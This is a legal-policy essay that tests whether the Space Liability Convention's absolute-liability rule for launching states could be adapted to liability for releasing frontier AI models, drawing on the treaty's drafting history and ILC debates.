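# Absolute Liability for Releasing a Frontier AI Model, Tested Against Space Law

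## The launching-state rule and what it would mean for a model release

Absolute liability for releasing a frontier AI model would require the person or company that first makes the model available to others (the releaser) to pay for the damage it causes, however careful the releaser was. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Space law has a precedent in the United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), or Liability Convention. Under it, a state that launches an object pays for the damage the object does on the ground, and nobody has to prove fault. No published proposal seems to apply the whole arrangement to AI models, so anyone testing it has to assemble the rule from the Convention's articles, liability law for other dangerous activities, and recent AI bills.

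### Fault, strict and absolute liability

Suppose a household's large water tank, which sits on a slope, bursts and floods the house below. Under fault liability, or negligence, the neighbours are compensated only if they show that the owners failed to take reasonable care, for instance by ignoring a leaking seam. Under strict liability, the neighbours don't have to show carelessness, but they must still show that the tank caused the flood. The owners may still have defences, such as that an earthquake broke the tank or a vandal cut it open. Absolute liability removes nearly all of these defences. The owners must pay for the damage even if an earthquake or a vandal caused the flood, and they escape liability only in some narrow case, such as when the neighbours themselves drilled into the tank. Lawyers draw the line between strict and absolute liability in different places, so checking which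 defences a rule allows is safer than relying on its label.

Suppose two households own the tank together. Joint and several liability lets the neighbours collect the whole loss from either household, which must then recover a share from the other. If one household is bankrupt, the other bears its share and the neighbours still get paid. Channelling directs every claim to one named party, say the owners, and bars claims against the welder and the plumber. Channelling claims to the operator is the main approach in liability treaties for particular industries, according to *Allocation of Liability for Environmental Harm*, a chapter in a book on damage outside national borders. A liability cap limits what a liable party must pay for one event, however much damage the flood causes.

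Part of the case for dropping the fault requirement in AI is about evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when the choices about design, training and safety are made inside a few companies' labs. That describes the problem fairly, but absolute liability removes only part of it. The claimant must still prove that the event caused the damage, as the International Institute of Space Law's *Space Liability* explains for the space rule. This is often easy with a falling satellite, but if a stranger has modified a model and someone else has put it to use, most of the dispute may be about causation.

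### How the Convention works

According to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, a UN legal subcommittee worked from 1963 to 1972 on the Convention, which entered into force in September 1972. *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025), from the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, lists 100 parties at the start of 2025.

The Convention builds on two articles of the United Nations' *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1967), or Outer Space Treaty. Article VII already made launching states liable for damage, but did not settle whether fault mattered or which excuses were open to them. Article VI makes a state responsible for its "national activities" in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and continually supervise. Pedrazzi (2008), in the encyclopedia entry *Outer Space, Liability for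 Damage*, points out that neither treaty expressly connects the two articles and that the Convention does not mention private launches. On the prevailing reading, Article VI fills this gap by attributing a company's launch to its home state. On a minority reading, which Pedrazzi had himself defended, the state would not be liable if it had authorised and supervised the company properly. AI law has no rule that attributes a company's conduct to its home state in the way the prevailing reading does, so a rule making states liable for model releases would have to create one.

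Article I of the Liability Convention defines damage as loss of life, personal injury or other harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. A launch includes an attempted launch, and a space object includes its component parts and the rocket that carried it. Pedrazzi reports that "space object" is usually read to include debris from dead satellites as well. The launching state is any state that launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or the facility. One satellite can therefore have four or more launching states, since one state's agency may buy the launch, a second state may perform it, a third may own the launch pad, and the pad may be in a fourth. This broad definition has left room for dispute over which states qualify.

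Under Article II, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage its object causes on the surface of the Earth or to aircraft in flight. Under Article III, when its object damages another state's space object anywhere other than on the Earth's surface, the launching state pays only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault. Pedrazzi explains the difference by noting that people on the ground are innocent victims by definition, whereas satellite operators have chosen to take part. A faithful translation to AI would keep this distinction. Someone who never used the model would have an absolute claim, while a company that built its product on the model and lost money when it failed would have to prove fault.

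Articles IV and V cover cases where more than one state is liable. If two satellites collide and the wreckage damages a third state, both launching states are absolutely liable to it, and it can collect full compensation from either. The launching states then divide the compensation according to their fault, or equally if nobody can establish each one's share. States that launch together are also jointly and severally liable, and a state that provides its territory or facility for the launch counts as a participant. Participants may agree on their shares beforehand, but the agreement does not bind the victim.

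Under Article VI of the Convention, a launching state is exonerated, meaning released from liability, only to the extent that it proves gross negligence, or intent to cause damage, by the claimant state or the people it represents. Ordinary carelessness by the victim makes no difference. A launching state whose own activity broke international law gets no exoneration. The Convention also has no exceptions for war, natural disaster or sabotage by a third party, although treaties on other hazards commonly include them. Read literally, it requires a state to compensate a foreign town even if a hacker steered the state's satellite into it. The lack of a sabotage exception would matter far more for AI models than for satellites, where the problem is mostly hypothetical, because misuse by strangers is one of the main worries about AI.

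Article VII excludes the launching state's own nationals from the Convention, along with foreigners who take part in operating the object or who are near the launch or recovery site by invitation. Private victims cannot bring claims under the Convention themselves. Under Articles VIII to XI, a state claims on the victim's behalf through diplomatic channels. The state of nationality has priority, followed by the state where the damage happened and then the state of permanent residence. The claimant state has one year from the damage, or from identifying the launching state, to bring the claim, with some extra time if it could not reasonably have known the facts. It does not have to try the launching state's courts first. Victims may sue in those courts, but their state cannot then pursue the same damage under the Convention.

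Compensation under Article XII must restore the victim to the condition that would have existed without the damage. The Convention sets no cap. If a year of diplomacy produces no settlement, either side can demand a Claims Commission under Articles XIV to XX. Each side appoints one member, and the two sides jointly choose a chairman. If they cannot agree on a chairman within four months, either may ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one. If one side refuses to appoint its member, the chairman can decide alone. The commission has a year to decide and must publish its decision with reasons. The decision is binding only if the parties have agreed to be bound; otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith.

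Pedrazzi considers the liability rules the Convention's strength and this settlement procedure its main flaw. By 2008 no state had set up a Claims Commission, and only one state, Canada, had brought a claim under the Convention, after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 came down on its territory in 1978. The text is clear and generous to victims, but there is very little practice to support calling it a proven model for AI.

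### What it means to release a model

A frontier AI model consists mainly of a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. A company can let others use the model in two ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on servers the company controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The company can monitor traffic, refuse requests, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model. With an open-weight release, the company publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. The company cannot see what happens on other people's machines or recall the copies.

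The comparison with a launch is imperfect in both cases. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it while it is in space. A hosted model fits this rule fairly well, since someone still controls it. Releasing weights for download resembles a launch in being hard to undo, but a launch puts up a countable number of objects, while a popular set of weights exists in an unknown number of copies that no one controls as a whole.

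People also change the copies. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of examples. It costs far less than the original training and can teach the model a specialist skill or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Merging combines the weights of several models directly. In the simplest version, if $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the parameters of two models with the same architecture, the merged model has parameters $\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Compression stores the weights less precisely so the model can run on cheaper machines. Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability without containing any of its parameters. Because distillation needs only outputs, someone can distil a hosted model whose weights were never released.

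All of these produce derived models, which test the Convention's notion of a component part in different ways. A piece of a satellite is still the launching state's object after a break-up. By analogy, a compressed copy is still the original releaser's model, and a lightly fine-tuned copy probably is too. A merged model looks more like a joint launch, except that the releasers of its parent models may never have heard of each other. A distilled student contains no part of the teacher, so it can't reasonably be called the teacher's component. Whoever publishes a derived model is also a releaser, so one harmful model may have a chain of releasers behind it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), a study of AI damage across borders, gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's openly available model. The chatbot gives patients wrong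 information. The firm's liability at home may be fairly clear, but the American company's liability remains unsettled.

Agents make it harder still to identify the launching party. An agent is a model set up to take actions through software tools over many steps with little supervision. The model selects an action, such as running a command or filling in a web form, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. The model then selects the next action. The person who chooses the agent's goal, tools and permissions may have no connection with the model's releaser. Arguably, the person who sets an agent running "launches" it, in which case liability for releasing the model would fall on the wrong party.

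### Should the company pay, or the state?

In one version of the proposed rule, the company that releases the model pays for the harm. Most people in AI policy think about liability this way, and it needs no treaty. One example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill written for American state legislatures. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from their models by treating their work as an ultra-hazardous activity, a legal category for activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully. Victims could sue in an ordinary court. The company would have a direct reason to think harder before releasing a model, and it could buy insurance. But victims might not be paid if the company went bankrupt or was based in a country whose courts ignored the judgment.

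In the other version, which is much closer to the Convention, the state from which the company releases the model pays. A state rarely disappears, and the prospect of a large bill gives it a reason to license and inspect its AI companies. It could pass the cost on to the company under its own law, though the Convention does not require this. The drawback is that victims would depend on their governments to take up their claims. Some of the Convention's rules would work badly in the company version. For example, excluding the launching state's nationals makes some sense in a treaty about debts between states, but in a rule about companies it would leave an American hospital with no claim over an American model.

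The objection to public money is serious. Tran finds wide support among scholars for compensating AI harm without proof of fault, but much less for making governments underwrite the whole scheme. Private companies drive most AI development for profit, and a public guarantee could let them keep the profits while taxpayers cover the losses. It could also give companies less reason to be careful. Tran considers state backing easier to justify where the government is deeply involved in the activity or benefits directly from it. Those conditions fit the early space age, when governments launched the rockets, far better than they fit a commercial model release.

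The location of developers, however, favors making states liable. At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese. An American or European statute aimed at companies that release models might not reach firms whose staff and assets are in China. State liability would make the same claim a matter between governments, but only if China had joined the treaty, and even then a Convention-style award would bind China only if it agreed.

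### Five questions for the evidence

Either version depends on facts that hold for satellites and may not hold for models. Five questions cover most of them.

The more victims can do to protect themselves, the harder it is to defend a liability rule that ignores their ordinary carelessness. A farmer can take no precautions against a falling satellite. A bank that loses money to an AI-assisted break-in is also a bystander, since it never agreed to the model's release, but it might have prevented the break-in by patching its software. Incident reports can help assess this if they record who was harmed and what the victims could have done to prevent it.

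The Convention assumes that a claimant can identify whose object fell. With AI, a claimant must first trace a running model to its origins and then establish which of several releasers counts as the launcher. The Future of Life Institute (2026) addresses the second question in a separate model bill on product liability. The bill defines "substantial alteration" as a change by someone other than the developer that alters the AI model's abilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably foresee, and that is the proximate (legally direct) cause of the harm. The Convention has no such concept. Allowing substantial alteration as a defence would make the AI rule strict rather than absolute, and would reintroduce foreseeability, which is closely related to fault.

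Causation may be hard to show for a model release. The Convention's drafters had mainly physical impact in mind, or the contamination that follows it. Pedrazzi leaves open whether the Convention covers damage that a satellite does by other means, such as radio waves, and adds that the causal link must in any case be fairly direct. A model usually causes harm through somebody's decision to use it or through a long series of tool calls. The releaser will also argue, sometimes correctly, that the user would have done the same thing with a rival model or a search engine.

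The definition of damage in Article I of the Convention easily covers death, injury and wrecked property, but it fits other AI harms badly. Tran recalls an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, an American company, after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The definition would not cover his loss, because a damaged reputation is neither an injury to health nor a loss of property. Lost data, interrupted business and the cost of cleaning up after an intrusion are harder to classify, and they could account for a large share of the losses.

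The threat of liability does little to deter someone too poor to pay the damages a court may order. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. A student who publishes a fine-tuned model is judgment-proof for almost any serious loss, and a large developer may be for a catastrophic one. Insurance is of limited help because, as Tran notes, private insurers do best where risks are fairly foreseeable and losses are bounded. By Tran's account, the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with this problem for nuclear power by having reactor operators buy private insurance up to a ceiling of 50 to 65 million dollars, with the federal government guaranteeing losses beyond it. A state can pay more than any insurer, but it is harder to compel, and it can leave the Convention on one year's notice under Article XXVII.

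## Why the treaty's drafters dropped the need to prove fault

Diplomats negotiated the Liability Convention from 1962 to 1971, and their arguments show what they expected absolute liability to achieve. The UN General Assembly had set up an Ad Hoc Committee of eighteen countries in December 1958, the year after the first Sputnik, to study the legal problems of space. The committee, whose *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee* (1959) came out the following July, raised six questions about liability, which Dembling lists in *A Liability Treaty for Outer Space Activities*: which injuries should count; whether liability should depend on fault; whether the rule should differ between the ground, the air and outer space; whether the amount should be limited; whether each state is liable for the whole if several take part; and what procedure should decide claims and get victims paid. Anyone drafting the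 proposed rule for AI would face nearly the same questions, except that the victim's relation to the model would matter more than the place of injury.

A Legal Sub-Committee took up the questions in 1962. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs dates the first American proposal to that year, Belgium's to 1963 and Hungary's to 1964; India and Italy added full drafts in 1968. In the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Summary Record of the Seventy-Fifth (Opening) Meeting* (1967), the British delegate observes that the members had examined all the legal issues and still had no single text. Fault was rarely the obstacle, though the delegates disagreed about almost everything else. Dembling, who had been on the American delegation for two earlier space treaties, reports that the Sub-Committee accepted liability without fault for damage on the ground throughout its work.

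The drafters needed a treaty because general international law did not settle whether liability required fault. *Liability for Damage Caused by Spacecraft* (Hailbronner, 1970) compares two decisions. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for an explosion in a minefield in its waters because Albania knew about the mines. That reasoning suggests fault liability, though scholars disagreed about this. In the Trail Smelter case, a tribunal required compensation for any further cross-border damage from a smelter, even if the smelter followed the operating rules the tribunal had set. A country harmed today by a model released abroad would face the same uncertainty, since no AI treaty settles whether fault matters.

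### What a claimant cannot prove

Ordinary negligence is one of three possible bases for liability that Dembling describes. Under it, the claimant state would have to find the malfunction that caused the accident and then show that carelessness caused the malfunction. A spacecraft has so many interacting components that this would often be impossible even with all the data, and the launching state's law might forbid it to disclose some of that data.

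The drafters could instead have presumed negligence and let the launching state rebut the presumption, as the Warsaw Convention did for airlines. Dembling objects that a tribunal would still have to decide what reasonable care was. Courts usually judge that from past experience of an activity, but there was little relevant experience because the technology changed quickly and missions differed from one another. Liability without fault avoids both problems, because the claimant only has to prove that the space object caused the damage.

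This reasoning applies well to AI models, because the records of testing and release decisions stay inside the developer's company. Even if the developer publishes the weights, an expert who runs the model cannot easily work out from billions of numbers why it produced a harmful output, and the weights do not show whether the developer saw the problem in testing and released the model anyway. As with space activities, experience is also limited, because each frontier model can do things its predecessors could not.

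Still, opacity alone doesn't justify absolute liability. A presumption of fault would put the burden of proof on the developer, which has the records, and a developer that had tested its model thoroughly could show that it had. Dembling's reply depends on there being no settled standard of care, and AI developers and regulators could develop one over time. Opacity is therefore a good reason to spare victims from proving fault, but a weaker reason to stop a developer from proving that it was careful. The argument from opacity is also weaker when a stranger has fine-tuned an open-weight model, because the developer that released it may know no more than the victim about what went wrong.

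### Who creates the risk and who benefits

Dembling thinks a more fundamental reason is that launching objects into space is unusually hazardous, and the state that creates the hazard and takes most of the benefit should not pass the risk to everyone else. Foster (1973), in *The Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, reports that the French delegate argued similarly that only the launching state drew any advantage from the vehicle, and that justice favoured a state whose role had been purely passive. Absolute liability also served the interests of most delegations. Sierra Leone's delegate remarked that liability mattered particularly to countries that launched nothing, since they were the potential victims.

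The delegates dropped the fault requirement in anticipation of harm. In 1970 Dembling knew of no death, injury or appreciable property damage from space activities that would support an international claim. But the physical danger was obvious. Hailbronner notes that a rocket that crashed within 50 or 100 miles of its launch site might still carry three quarters of its fuel. The drafters could also borrow from treaties on falling aircraft (1952), nuclear installations (1960) and nuclear ships (1962), all of which had dropped the fault requirement. The case for calling a model release unusually hazardous is less obvious. It depends on what the model can do and which safeguards survive the release, so its strength could vary from one frontier model to the next.

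Bulgaria's delegate objected to the argument from benefit at the time, saying that if states explored space for the good of all mankind, all states should share the risks, and that making only the launching states pay would discourage them. Foster, who otherwise defends the Convention's approach, concedes that this was a valid point. Hailbronner mentions a proposal to act on it, under which the operator would pay up to a realistic amount and a pool funded by the world community would cover the rest. He thought governments were very unlikely to agree, given the state of the UN's finances.

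Bulgaria's objection has little force when a company sells access to a hosted model and keeps the revenue. It has much more when a developer gives the weights away, because much of the value then goes to strangers who download the model for free. The developer may still gain, for instance by attracting engineers, selling hosting and support, or drawing customers away from a competitor's paid product. For a large company, those gains could easily exceed what it would have earned in licence fees, but a university group may get little beyond citations. The benefit argument therefore supports absolute liability for firms that publish weights as a business strategy, but only weakly for people who publish them as a gift.

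Foster adds that in domestic law, a business under absolute liability usually passes the expense on to the public that benefits from its activity. Foster saw no practical way to spread the losses from space accidents across the world like that. A publisher of free weights can't pass on the expense by raising prices, as a company that charges for hosted access can.

### Bystanders and fellow spacefarers

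Hailbronner makes the same distinction as Pedrazzi between bystanders and people who take part in space activities, and stresses that people on the ground cannot protect themselves. Because of this distinction, the drafters kept the requirement to prove fault for damage that one space object does to another.

The drafters took several years to reach this position. According to Foster, the first American draft convention, from 1964, left out collisions between space objects, so each side would bear its own loss. A revised draft that year made liability absolute wherever the damage happened. Everyone else disliked it, and Mexico's delegate called the results absurd. Suppose a $5 million satellite and a $500 million space laboratory destroy each other in a collision. If each owner is absolutely liable to the other, the satellite's owner pays $500 million and gets $5 million back, even if the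 laboratory's operators caused the crash. Dembling calls such a recovery a windfall because both states had taken on about the same risk.

Italy suggested presuming that both sides were at fault. Foster thinks this would usually have led to the same result, because neither side could easily find the evidence to clear itself. At the 1968 session the United States changed its position and put forward a text based on Hungarian and Japanese proposals, under which a launching state pays for damage to another space object only if it was at fault. Shipping law already worked this way. Under a Brussels convention of 1910, a ship that caused a collision paid for it, and if nobody could establish the cause, each owner bore its own loss.

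Dembling would have treated a collision between a spacecraft and an aircraft like one between two spacecraft. Hailbronner disagreed because the aircraft's passengers and crew had not willingly accepted the risks of spaceflight and their aircraft could not get out of the way. He preferred to presume that the spacecraft was at fault. The final text went further and gave aircraft in flight the same absolute protection as people on the ground. The protection depended on whether the victims had joined in space activities, and altitude was only a rough guide to that.

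A company that builds a product on a model is in much the same position as another satellite operator. It can study the published test results, test the model itself, restrict the tools it connects to the model, or choose a different one. The windfall objection also applies. If a trading firm runs a free model and loses $500 million, absolute liability would make the releaser insure the firm's business without knowing its size or sharing its profits, so fault seems the better rule for such a loss.

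Other people are harder to place. A patient whose hospital uses a model resembles an airline passenger, who has chosen to fly but not to share the sky with rockets. By the drafters' reasoning, the releaser should be absolutely liable to the patient, but the hospital should have to prove fault to recover its own losses. Someone who uses a chatbot directly has chosen to take part, though only in a limited sense if nobody has explained the risks. The closest comparison in the space debate is a foreign guest invited to watch a launch. Dembling thought such guests had assumed some of the risk and perhaps should recover only if they proved fault. The Convention doesn't cover them at all, and it would be harsh to exclude the millions of people who use chatbots in the same way.

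### Which excuses survived

The drafts differed over what should release a launching state from absolute liability. According to Hailbronner, the American draft excused the launching state if the injured state had acted wilfully or recklessly. Hungary's draft covered wilful acts and gross negligence, and added natural disasters. The Indian and Italian drafts had no comparable provisions. Many delegations found "natural disaster" too vague, and in 1968 Hungary's delegate offered to remove it.

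Foster records that only the Soviet bloc wanted an excuse for *force majeure*, meaning events beyond anyone's control. The British and Indian delegates replied that the only relevant question was whether the damage would have occurred but for the launch. Poland and Canada each suggested excusing damage caused by a third party, but the Convention does not include that excuse either.

In 1969 the Sub-Committee approved the clause that became Article VI, which releases a launching state from liability only to the extent that it proves gross negligence or intent on the claimant's side. Delegates from Canada, Italy and Japan worried that "gross negligence" had no clear meaning even in some of the legal systems that used it. Foster places it between ordinary inattention and conscious indifference to the consequences. Hailbronner was more concerned about the sentence that denies this release to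 a state whose activities break international law. States could not agree on what "peaceful purposes" meant in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, so they would surely disagree about which space activities were lawful.

For AI, developers would ask first for the excuse that Poland and Canada proposed. Bringing it back would free the releaser from paying for much of the harm people fear most, such as attacks by criminals who have downloaded a model. Without it, the releaser would have to compensate those criminals' victims. The British and Indian test doesn't help much here. It picks out a real cause for space objects, which can't fall from the sky unless they were launched, but a great many later events would not have happened in quite the same way without the release of a popular model.

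The gross negligence clause is easier to apply to AI. A hospital that ignored repeated warnings about a security flaw for a year might lose part of its award after an AI-assisted break-in, but one that installed the fix a week late would keep all of it.

### How much, for what, and under whose law

The United States wanted to limit what a launching state would have to pay, though its drafts named no sum. Its delegate pointed out that every multilateral agreement on liability had some limit. Dembling cites limits of $100 million in the nuclear ships convention, $120 million in a 1963 supplement to the treaty on nuclear installations, and $500 million in American agreements about visits by the nuclear ship *Savannah*. According to Foster, Hungary's 1964 draft also included a limit. Hailbronner reports that by the end of the decade only the American draft had one, and a large majority of countries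 opposed it.

The Convention ended up with no ceiling on liability. Foster lists ten objections to a ceiling. Some delegates said that nobody could set a realistic figure for a technology that was still developing, or that any limit would contradict the promise of full compensation. Iran's delegate feared that launching states would take less care. The American delegate answered that the parties could set the figure high enough to cover all foreseeable damage and revise it from time to time. Australia, Belgium, Canada and Iran were willing to accept a very high ceiling as a compromise if states could still claim the excess under general international law. Hailbronner sympathised with the American position because unlimited liability might deter smaller countries from space activities. He suggested compulsory insurance with limits graded to the risk.

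Two of the objections to a ceiling are directly relevant to AI. India and Japan argued that the nuclear treaties were a poor precedent because space activities had no comparable system of inspection or safety standards. By that reasoning, AI developers should get a ceiling only if they also accept outside inspection. Britain and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) pointed out that the treaties with ceilings placed liability on private operators, whereas the space treaty placed it on states. The precedents therefore support a ceiling much more strongly if the company that releases a model pays than if its home state does.

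The dispute over nuclear damage was also partly about money. Most of the Soviet bloc wanted to leave such damage to a separate treaty, and the Soviet delegate called the risk minimal. According to Foster, the Canadian and American delegates replied that a claimant would struggle to separate nuclear damage from damage done by the impact or an explosion. India's delegate was prepared to exclude nuclear damage if the space powers formally promised to keep nuclear material off their spacecraft. Everyone eventually agreed to include nuclear damage.

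The Convention's drafters applied one rule to everything their definition of damage covered, which is awkward for proposals that single out the worst AI harms. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm has to distinguish catastrophes from other damage, so claimants would have to argue about whether their harm was catastrophic, an argument the drafters avoided.

They also had to decide which law to use in measuring the loss. The Soviet Union and Hungary proposed the law of the launching state, but that state could then pass a statute to reduce the compensation it owed. Belgium and many others preferred the law of the place where the damage happened, which the victims would know best. Foster notes that the claimant's legislature could then increase the compensation. Dembling adds that people with identical injuries in different countries might receive very different sums.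 In 1969 the Sub-Committee settled on international law, unless the two sides agreed to use another.

If a chatbot gave the same false medical advice in thirty countries, the drafters' solution would at least apply the same starting standard to every victim's claim. But international law gives little guidance on how to value lost data or an interrupted business, so a tribunal would have to create much of that standard itself.

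### Awards that bind only the willing

The Western states thought it essential that an independent third party settle any dispute that diplomacy could not. The Soviet Union and Hungary would accept neither arbitration nor the International Court of Justice. Hungary proposed a committee with equal numbers from each side. The American delegate pointed out that in a straightforward case this would mean one representative of the launching state and one of the claimant. Hailbronner thought such a body obviously could never reach a final decision. The compromise was the Claims Commission, whose awards are normally only recommendations. Foster believes there would probably have been no convention without this compromise.

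Canada, Iran, Japan and Sweden had doubts about the articles on compensation and on settling disputes, and they reserved their positions when the Sub-Committee adopted the draft in June 1971. The UN General Assembly's *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1971) records what followed in the Assembly's First Committee.

On 8 November, Canada proposed adding a paragraph to Article XIX that would have let any party declare, at any time, that it would treat the Claims Commission's decisions as binding in disputes with other states that had made the same declaration. Three days later Belgium, speaking for the sponsors, offered a milder alternative in which the resolution accompanying the Convention would note that a state may make such a declaration on becoming a party. Canada then did not press its amendment to a vote. The committee approved the Convention by 90 votes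 to none, with Canada, Iran, Japan and Sweden abstaining. The full General Assembly adopted it on 29 November, and Foster records the same four abstentions.

The milder version still let states accept binding awards, but it left the idea out of the treaty, which made it easier to ignore. Canada's later claim over Cosmos 954 was against the Soviet Union, the chief opponent of binding awards.

The delegates of the 1960s were able to agree on a generous rule for victims partly because no state would have to obey a tribunal that applied it. A treaty that made states liable for model releases could easily end up with the same combination of a generous rule and non-binding rulings.

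### Could the rule spread to other dangerous activities?

None of the drafters' main reasons applies only to space. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law, later spent years trying to write general rules on harm that lawful activities in one country cause in another. In a 1991 report, its Special Rapporteur on the subject, Julio Barboza, raised the possibility of absolute state liability.

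The yearbook of the International Law Commission (1991) records the reply of the Soviet member, Yuri Barsegov, on 19 June. He doubted that states would agree to pay for all the harm private people did to foreigners, including harm done by the owners of houses and cars. He also did not accept the Liability Convention as a precedent, saying its drafters had assumed that states would carry out all future space activities.

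He was wrong about what the drafters knew. Foster records that Soviet-bloc delegates had tried and failed, in the Sub-Committee's early sessions, to keep private companies out of space. A 1962 American statute had already set up the privately owned Communications Satellite Corporation, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 expressly covered private activities.

Barsegov more accurately described how the negotiators designed the liability rules. Hailbronner complained in 1970 that the talks relied too much on the idea that only states act in space. He expected many private launches in the near future, and thought the companies might then have to carry insurance and bear primary responsibility, with their states bearing secondary responsibility. The Convention contains no such arrangement, so private ownership of an AI model does not in itself rule out liability like the Convention's. Making a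 state answer for a private launch is defensible because the state must authorise and supervise it, but governments have no general duty to authorise and supervise model releases.

The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2227th meeting* (1991) covers the next day's debate, on 20 June. Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz wanted different rules for different hazards. For ordinary dangerous activities, he would have reversed the burden of proof, so that a state could escape liability by showing that it had taken all necessary precautions. For nuclear activities, he now preferred strict and unlimited state liability, with international help for poor countries that could not pay, although he had earlier argued that states should pay only if at fault. For environmental damage that was hard to trace to a source, he thought the Commission should attempt only a declaration of aims for the time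 being.

Model releases do not fit neatly into any one of these classes. A disaster traced to a single hosted model might justify treating its developer's state like the operator of a nuclear plant. Harm that builds up from thousands of modified copies is more like pollution, and Arangio-Ruiz thought a treaty on pollution was premature.

Stephen McCaffrey, at the same meeting, wanted the private parties to pay first. The state would step in only where a victim could get no redress, for example because the harm had too many sources to tell apart. Summing up on 21 June, Barboza found that the members virtually agreed that private liability should come first, with state liability as a fallback.

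Under an AI rule modeled on that pattern, the company that released the model would pay, and its home state would pay only if the victim could not find a liable company or collect from it. Governments would probably resist this most for open-weight models, because the publisher of a harmful version may be anonymous, and the state could then become the main source of compensation.

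## Whom states treated as the launcher

The definition of the liable party matters much more when liability doesn't depend on fault, because a party that meets the definition can't escape liability by showing that it was careful. The Liability Convention's drafters disagreed about how to treat states that only lent a launch site. Model releases involve similar supporting parties, such as the website that hosts the weights and the data centre where the developer trained the model. Anyone drafting the proposed rule would have to decide whether these parties count as releasers.

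### States that only lend a launch site

The American and Hungarian drafts of the Liability Convention adopted the 1967 Outer Space Treaty's list of liable states, which included those that only supplied the territory or facility for a launch. According to Hailbronner, some states doubted that a state should be liable merely for lending them. The French delegate warned that automatic liability would stop many countries from doing so.

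France proposed instead that the state that launched the object and benefited from it be liable first. The state that lent the launch site would pay only if the victim could not establish the launching state's liability, either because the lender could not identify the borrower or because the launching state had not joined the convention. But some lenders might also reserve the right to inspect the safety precautions or take part in the launch itself, so Britain suggested adding to the French text a test of whether a state "actively and substantially participates" in the launch.

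The American delegate replied that a state that merely lent its territory or facilities was already liable under the 1967 treaty. Italy's draft explicitly made the lender a launching state even if it took no active part in the launch or in controlling the flight. The Convention's final definition follows the American and Italian position. If country A's rocket takes off from a pad in country B and falls on country C, C can collect full compensation from B. Under the French plan, C would normally have had to claim from A.

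Hailbronner also preferred the American and Italian position. He thought that "substantial participation" was too vague to apply and that victims would be better protected if every state involved was liable. Some writers objected that it was unreasonable to hold a lender liable when the state controlling the spacecraft had made the mistake. He answered that this objection no longer held once the drafters accepted absolute liability for damage on the ground, because a victim's claim no longer depended on whose mistake caused the crash.

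In AI, the closest counterpart to the lender is the website that hosts the weights. The French warning applies more strongly to a hosting site than it did to Australia or any other state with a launch range. The site may carry a huge number of files, earn little or nothing from each, and have no practical way to test them. If it were fully liable for every model it stored, it would probably stop accepting most of them.

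The French order of payment seems to suit AI better than it suited rockets. A hosting site that could name the releaser would not have to pay as long as the law could reach the releaser, so the site would have a reason to check the identity of people who upload models. A state that lends a launch pad has little need for that incentive, because it probably knows who used the pad. The plan's weakness is that the site would still have to pay for harm from anonymous uploads, so a cautious site would refuse them.

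### Minor partners and missing registers

Dembling supported joint and several liability for states that launch together, but he worried about holding states liable when they had only a faint connection to the launch. His examples were a state that supplied one small component, a state with a minor experiment aboard, and a state that sent a technical observer. He thought none of the three should be liable. Tribunals would have to decide such cases on their facts, but he wanted the treaty to define substantial participation as far as possible. He warned that too broad a definition might discourage countries from cooperating in space.

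Similar minor partners contribute to AI models. A university may supply a small set of training examples, a start-up may bundle its software with the release, and an outside laboratory may test the model for dangerous abilities beforehand. The tester is the most important one to exclude from liability. If testing a model made the laboratory jointly liable for any harm the model later caused, independent testers would have good reason to refuse the work, and developers would release models with fewer checks.

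The Convention does not define substantial participation. The state that supplied a small component and the state that sent an observer are probably not liable, because neither counts as a launching state. The state with the experiment is more likely to be liable, because paying for a place on another country's satellite resembles procuring a launch.

Dembling also described a suggestion that the drafters left out, which would have softened joint liability. The partners could have filed their agreement on shares with the UN Secretary-General, and a victim could then have collected from each partner only that partner's share, unless one of them failed to pay on time. This would have protected minor partners, but the victim would have had to pursue several governments for one loss.

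Channelling all claims to the operator would have avoided most of these arguments. Hailbronner considered the European nuclear treaty a possible model. Under it, an operator that had paid victims could recover the money only from someone who had intended the damage or had agreed by contract to bear it. One party could then insure the whole activity under a single policy. Critics replied that channelling would cause confusion in joint projects and let the state that provided the facilities escape liability.

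The more basic obstacle was that a victim had to identify the operator. A reactor stays where it was built, but a fragment of a space object may carry no clue to its owner. Hailbronner concluded that channelling would be difficult without compulsory international registration of space objects. In 1961 the UN General Assembly had called on states to report their launches for a register. France drafted a separate convention on registration, and Italy's liability draft would have required states to register each object nationally or with the UN and to notify the UN before launch. For military reasons, states were reluctant to register everything.

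A Registration Convention entered into force in 1976, four years after the Liability Convention. The UN space committee (COPUOS)'s *Report of the Legal Subcommittee on its forty-first session* (2002) recorded that 44 states had joined it by April 2002, compared with 82 for the Liability Convention. Some objects were still missing from the UN register. The broad definition of the launching state partly made up for these gaps, because a victim that could not discover who operated a satellite might still find out where it had taken off.

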